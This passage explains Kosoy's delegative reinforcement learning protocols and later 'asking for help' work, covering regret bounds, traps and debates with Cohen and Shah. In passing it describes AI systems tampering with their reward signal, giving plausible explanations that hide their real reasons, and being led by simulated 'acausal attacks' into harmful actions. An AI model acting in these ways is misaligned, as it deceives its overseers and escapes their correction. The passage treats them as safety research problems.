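Kosoy suggested that the advisor keep a "diary" of their reasoning, which would count as part of the environment. An advisor who would never build a reactor without first reading an explanation of it would teach the AI not to do so either. The AI would have to explain its own plans in a way the advisor might have written. Taylor thought this amounted to requiring transparency. Kosoy accepted the comparison, but said that here transparency would follow from the delegation protocol and some relatively mild assumptions, with no separate technique needed.

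One of those assumptions is that writing in the diary has no side effects on the world, even though the diary is meant to influence its reader. Kosoy also acknowledged that the idea still needed a formal analysis, with the advisor modelled as a learning agent too. Imitating the advisor's explanations also doesn't ensure that the AI gives its real reasons. An explanation could be plausible and match the advisor's style but leave out the consideration that decided the plan.

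### Side effects of delegation and hostile hypotheses

In reality, it can matter who takes an action, since advisors at least remember what they did, as Kosoy pointed out. She thought the agent might handle this by using incomplete models, which predict some features of the world and allow any behaviour in the rest.

The protocol also needs an advisor who is ready to act on any round, which is unrealistic if the agent acts many times a second. The advisor could instead choose a plan for several rounds at once, but the number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of rounds. With three actions and two observations, there are 2,187 deterministic plans for three rounds. If each plan counts as one action, the factor |A|³ in the regret bound rises from 27 to about 10 billion.

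A different danger comes from the agent's own prior. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had described how a hostile superintelligence elsewhere might simulate an AI's situation so closely that the AI couldn't tell whether it was in the simulation. At a critical moment, the AI might take a harmful action because it expected the simulation to reward it. Kosoy calls this an "acausal attack", since the attacker needs no physical contact with the AI's world. In 2017 she conjectured that DIRL offers some protection, because the agent delegates when the best choice of an important action depends on whether it is in the simulation, and the advisor's choice is evidence that it isn't.

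However, the agent may need a very long time scale if its prior gives the true hypothesis a low probability. If there were 2^100 hostile hypotheses, each as probable as the true one, Lemma A would apply only at time scales above about 2 × 10^90.

In a 2021 discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about an imitation learner that asks for help when its models disagree, one commenter sketched a bound for a simplified case with two actions, where every hypothesis predicts the human's choice with certainty. If the hostile hypotheses have a total prior probability of ε and the true one has at least δ, the learner needs to ask on the order of log(1/ε) + ε/δ times. While the total probability of the remaining hypotheses is well above ε, each question eliminates about half of it. After that, each question eliminates at least one hypothesis, which has a probability of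 at least δ. With ε = 1% and δ = 0.01%, this gives roughly a hundred questions.

Another commenter accepted the bound but thought ε/δ might well be 2^100 or more. They also expected a bound of order ε²/δ² for humans whose choices are partly random, as the advisor's are in DIRL.

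## Weaker advisors and later proofs, 2017 to 2026

In October 2017 Kosoy described a second protocol, Delegative Reinforcement Learning (DRL), which works even if the advisor often makes poor choices. But it requires that the agent see its reward and that the environment be a finite Markov decision process (MDP). This means there are finitely many states and actions, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and the reward depends only on the state. An MDP can still contain traps, as the two-state example does.

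The advisor has to be sane. This means that for some fixed ε > 0, in every state, the advisor

- never takes an action that enters a trap, and
- takes a long-run optimal action with a probability above ε.

Kosoy makes this exact by writing the value of each action as a series in powers of 1 − γ, which is roughly 1/t. The first term is the long-run value, which traps reduce. The second term reflects losses worth a fixed number of rounds of reward. A sane advisor can incur the second kind of loss most of the time, as long as they always have some chance of picking an action that loses nothing in either term.

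| | DIRL | DRL |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Hidden from the agent | Visible to the agent |
| Environment | May respond to the entire history | Finite MDP |
| The agent is uncertain about | Environment, goal and advisor | Environment and advisor |
| Advisor | β-rational, with β growing faster than t^(2/3) | Sane, with a fixed ε |
| Total regret, in rounds of reward | Order t^(2/3) if β is of order t | Order t^(3/4) |
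| Delegations | Order t^(2/3) | Order t^(1/4) |

Sanity is stricter than β-rationality about traps, though weaker in other respects. A sane advisor must never enter a trap, while a β-rational one may do so with some tiny probability.

In the earlier example with three actions, suppose the advisor never picks the trap, but picks the rewarding action 40% of the time and the harmless action with no reward 60% of the time. This advisor isn't β-rational for any β, because the action they pick most often isn't optimal, but they are sane with ε = 0.3. A DRL agent needs to delegate only until the advisor has picked the rewarding action once, which takes 2.5 delegations on average. It then repeats that action forever, while the advisor alone would earn 40% of the achievable reward.

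### The algorithm of 2019

Kosoy gave an explicit algorithm and more detailed bounds in her 2019 paper, which she wrote for a workshop on safe machine learning at the ICLR conference, according to MIRI. The agent starts with N equally probable hypotheses. Each one specifies how the environment changes state and how likely the advisor is to take each action in each state. The agent then proceeds as follows:

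1. At the start of each interval of T rounds, it draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs.
2. In each round, it looks up a long-run optimal action under that hypothesis.
3. If there is any remaining hypothesis under which the advisor would never take this action in the current state, the agent delegates. Otherwise it takes the action.
4. It updates its beliefs on the new state and, if it delegated, on the advisor's choice.
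5. It drops every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η, and rescales the rest.

If the agent drops the hypothesis it drew, then for the rest of the interval it takes actions that the advisor might take under every remaining hypothesis. If no such action exists, it delegates.

As long as the true hypothesis remains, the agent takes only actions that the real advisor might take. A sane advisor never enters a trap, so the agent never has to work out for itself which actions are dangerous.

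Each delegation is also informative. Under the drawn hypothesis, the advisor takes the proposed action with probability above ε, and under some other remaining hypothesis they never take it. Since both hypotheses have probability at least η, the expected information from the advisor's choice is at least of order ηε. In DIRL, the probabilities of the advisor's choices may differ only slightly between two hypotheses, and the guaranteed information shrinks with the square of the threshold. The DRL agent therefore needs far fewer delegations.

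Kosoy proves that the normalised regret, averaged over the N hypotheses, is at most a constant times

ηN + τ/T + √(T · ln N / (tη)) + (T · ln N / (tη²)) · (1/ε + |A|).

Here |A| is the number of actions, and τ is roughly the number of rounds of reward that a recoverable mistake can lose. The first term covers the risk of dropping the true hypothesis, and the second covers the reward lost by changing plans between intervals. The third comes from following wrong hypotheses while learning, and the fourth from delegation. Increasing the interval length T reduces the second term but increases the last two. Lowering the threshold η reduces the first term but also increases the last two. If T is of order t^(1/4) and η of order t^(−1/4), all four terms are of order t^(−1/4). Total regret is then of order t^(3/4), or (1 − γ)^(−3/4).

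For each hypothesis separately, the normalised regret is at most a constant times

[N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (τ + 1) / t]^(1/4).

The number of hypotheses, N, has the largest effect on the regret bound, which grows like N^(3/2). An advisor who is 16 times less likely to take the optimal action at most doubles the bound. With three actions, ε = 0.1, τ = 1 and the unspecified constant set to 1, the bound falls below 1 only when t exceeds about 60 million for ten hypotheses, or about 2 × 10^20 for a thousand.

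The number of delegations is typically of order t^(1/4), or (1 − γ)^(−1/4), and grows in proportion to N^(3/2) and (1/ε + |A|)^(3/4), apart from a logarithmic factor. This result bounds the probability that the agent delegates more than K times, whereas the DIRL theorem bounds the expected number of delegations. The bound includes a small term for runs where the agent drops the true hypothesis. The designer has to fix the time scale in advance because T and η depend on it.

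### Which environments the result covers

Michael Cohen, who has also worked on agents that ask for help, objected to the October 2017 result in a comment on Kosoy's post. In one proof, Kosoy assumes that every state is reachable from the starting state, since unreachable states can be discarded. Cohen pointed out that discarding them might leave only one state, and thought the result applied only to ergodic MDPs, where an agent can get from any state to any other.

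The objection fails because an agent that can reach a state may not be able to return from it. In the two-state example, the agent can reach s2 from s1 by taking the fatal action, so Kosoy's step keeps both states, and s2 is still a trap. The step removes only states that the agent could never enter, and those have no effect on its reward.

Cohen also questioned Kosoy's remark that standard regret bounds apply only to learning in episodes. He had a point here, because regret bounds for environments without traps don't require episodes.

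In November 2017, Kosoy showed with a counterexample that the restriction to finite MDPs is a real limit. An agent can choose a, b or "commit", and earns nothing until it commits. If it commits on round n, it receives rewards over about the next n rounds and nothing after that. In one universe, the frequency of these rewards equals the share of a among its earlier choices, and in the other, the share of b.

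A single wrong choice between a and b loses only about one round's reward, so an advisor who flips a coin between them and commits at the right time meets the spirit of the sanity condition. But this advisor behaves the same way in both universes, and so does the environment until the agent commits. By then the agent can no longer change the shares, and in one of the two universes it loses at least half the achievable value. A finite MDP can't produce this problem at long time scales, because it has too few states to keep an ever-growing count.

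### Corrupt states and catastrophes

The agent in DRL sees a reward signal, so it might tamper with that signal. Kosoy therefore divides the states into corrupt and uncorrupt ones, and assumes nothing about the advisor or the reward signal in corrupt states. In uncorrupt states, the advisor must be sane and must never take an action that could lead to corruption, and there must be a nearly optimal action that is certain to avoid corruption. Any two hypotheses must agree on the reward after every history that leads to an uncorrupt state under both.

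The agent then replaces the corrupt states in each hypothesis with a single inescapable state with zero reward, and runs the same algorithm. Regret is still of order t^(3/4). MIRI noted that the protection against traps also covers harmful changes the agent might make to itself.

Kosoy considered the requirement unrealistic for humans, because it assumes that the advisor can already avoid any catastrophe. If somebody else might build a hostile AI on any given day, each day of delay reduces long-run value. A sane advisor would therefore have to take the best countermeasure at once, and would hardly need the agent's help.

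*Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (November 2017) relaxes this assumption by requiring the advisor to be fully sane only once the danger is over. Until then, the advisor may let catastrophes happen at a low rate. In Kosoy's example, a hidden code of n binary digits ends the danger, and each round carries a catastrophe risk of order n^(−5). The advisor tries digits at random and would need about 2^n rounds to find the code, so for large n a catastrophe would almost certainly happen first. However, the advisor is much more likely to accept the right code than a wrong one. An agent with a fixed number of candidate codes can use this to find the right one, and its probability of catastrophe goes to zero at least as fast as n^(−1/4) as n grows.

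### Rohin Shah's doubts

In 2019 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah questioned the focus on traps. He thought AI systems were extremely unlikely to cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident, and he worried much more about systems that deliberately worked against people. Kosoy replied that most deliberate catastrophes also involve ignorance. For example, an agent that hacks its own reward channel does so on purpose, but is also mistaken about which states are corrupt. A DRL agent would instead delegate to the advisor if, under some hypothesis it had not ruled out, the advisor would never take such an action.

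Shah also doubted that DRL could solve reward hacking, since the agent maximises a given reward function and can't learn a different one. Kosoy answered that the version with corrupt states solves it by keeping the agent out of those states. Shah agreed that an agent shouldn't explore a state in which it has scrambled a person's brain to get high rewards, but he thought the main difficulty was having the right hypotheses.

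He gave the example of an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and builds a complicated gadget. The advisor doesn't realise that the gadget is a self-replicating robot that turns matter into paperclips. Kosoy expected that an advisor wouldn't act on a plan they didn't understand, in which case the AI couldn't either, and again suggested the diary.

Shah was right about the hypotheses as far as the theorem goes, because it requires the true hypothesis to be on the list with its corrupt states correctly marked. Kosoy argued that finding a suitable prior is no harder for a safe agent than for a capable one, since a superintelligent agent has to model people anyway. Shah disagreed because he expected many more hypotheses to lead to capable behaviour than to behaviour that was both capable and safe.

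He also asked whether DRL was just a more efficient way to have a human review all of the AI's actions. Kosoy said this was more or less true of the current version. She hoped a later version would instead limit how far the AI's policy could depart from the advisor's, so that the AI would act like the advisor at their best.

### Kosoy's agenda since 2023

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy describes a different alignment protocol, called Physicalist Superimitation. It is still hypothetical and is meant to learn a user's values reliably and act on them. It builds on infra-Bayesian physicalism, her theory of agents that reason about themselves as part of the physical world. She also names Physicalist Superimitation as a candidate protocol in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for her research group. Kosoy is an author of more recent papers on learners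 that may give several answers at once and on decisions under models that leave some probabilities open.

### Asking for help without a list of hypotheses

Other researchers have since studied learning with traps and an advisor. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) replaces Kosoy's list of hypotheses with an assumption about similar situations. In each round, the agent receives an input, such as a medical scan, and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe, and the agent never sees it. The product of the payoffs is the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. Regret is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's, so the mentor doesn't have to be perfect.

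Both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help have to go to zero here as the number of rounds T grows. Sublinear regret would not be enough, because an agent with a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe per round loses very little on average but has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds.

An assumption called local generalization lets the agent apply what it learns to similar inputs. If two inputs are a distance r apart, responding to one with the mentor's action for the other changes the payoff by at most L · r, for some constant L. For example, if L is 0.1 per millimetre and the mentor has shown what to do about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, doing the same for a 3.1 mm spot adds at most one percentage point to the risk.

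This assumption alone is not sufficient. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never causes one. In their construction, the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, an interval divided into many small sections. Each section has its own correct action, which the agent can't infer from the other sections. Because the sections are small, local generalization keeps the loss from each wrong action small, but the agent has to guess in every section where it hasn't asked.

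With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and 100 questions, the agent guesses wrong about half a million times. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent's chance of survival is about 4 in a million.

The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that an agent could learn if there were no catastrophes. One sufficient condition is that the class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs aren't too concentrated. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every way of assigning one of two actions to each input. If an adversary chooses the inputs, the class must instead have a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure for inputs that may depend on what has happened so far. Under either condition, the regret and the rate at which the agent asks the mentor go to zero.

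### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve nothing else. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026) extended the result to reward in MDPs that may have infinitely many states and contain traps. They compare the agent's total reward with the mentor's when both start from the same state and each follows its own trajectory. If the agent enters a trap on the first round and the mentor doesn't, the comparison therefore includes the reward the agent loses in every later round. Local generalization now applies to the probabilities of the next state.

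The algorithm uses an ordinary learning method to predict the mentor's action. If the agent has already seen the mentor take the predicted action in a state within some distance r of the current one, it follows the prediction. Otherwise it asks the mentor. It also asks in a few randomly chosen rounds to improve its predictions.

The case where a single number describes the state shows how the proof works. Up to constants and logarithms, the agent asks in T^(3/4) random rounds, which limits its wrong predictions to about T^(1/4). It sets r to T^(−1/2), so each wrong action changes the probabilities of the next state by at most about T^(−1/2), and the total change is at most T^(−1/4). A trap can lose the agent at most T rounds of reward, so even if every such change led to a trap, regret would be at most of order T^(3/4). The agent needs about T^(1/2) further questions to become familiar with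 the whole range of states.

If n numbers describe the state, both regret and the number of questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again without logarithms. Over a million rounds, this gives about 32,000 questions for n = 1 and 534,000 for n = 10. With n = 10, it would take 10^22 rounds for the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question to fall to a tenth.

Plaut and colleagues name Kosoy's 2019 paper as one of only two earlier works that use outside help to guarantee low regret on reward in MDPs with traps. In their introduction, they claim the first such guarantee for infinite state spaces. In their conclusion, they omit the restriction to infinite state spaces, which makes the claim too broad because Kosoy had already proved a result for finite ones, though with discounted rewards and a finite list of hypotheses.

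They also write that Kosoy's regret bound grows linearly with the number of states, but her bound contains no such term. The number of states affects the bound indirectly, through τ and the number of hypotheses, N. Suppose there are ten states and two actions, and the agent considers two possible outcomes for each of the 20 combinations. It then needs 2^20 hypotheses, or about a million, and the factor N^(3/2) is about a billion. The later approach doesn't need a list of hypotheses, but the agent has to know the class of policies that includes the mentor's policy.

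The two approaches also have different targets. Kosoy's agent approaches the best achievable value even if its advisor rarely acts optimally. Plaut and colleagues' agent only has to match its mentor, who must follow a fixed, deterministic policy. If the mentor always picks a harmless action that earns nothing, an agent that does the same has zero regret. The easier target means the agent doesn't need to see the reward. It also doesn't need to infer the goal, as a DIRL agent does, because it only learns what the mentor would do.

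Neither Kosoy nor Plaut and colleagues tested their algorithms experimentally. Plaut and colleagues say theirs is not ready for practical use, partly because it requires very large computations. It also has to measure perfectly how far a new state is from those it has asked about, and reliably recognising unfamiliar situations is still a major open problem in machine learning.
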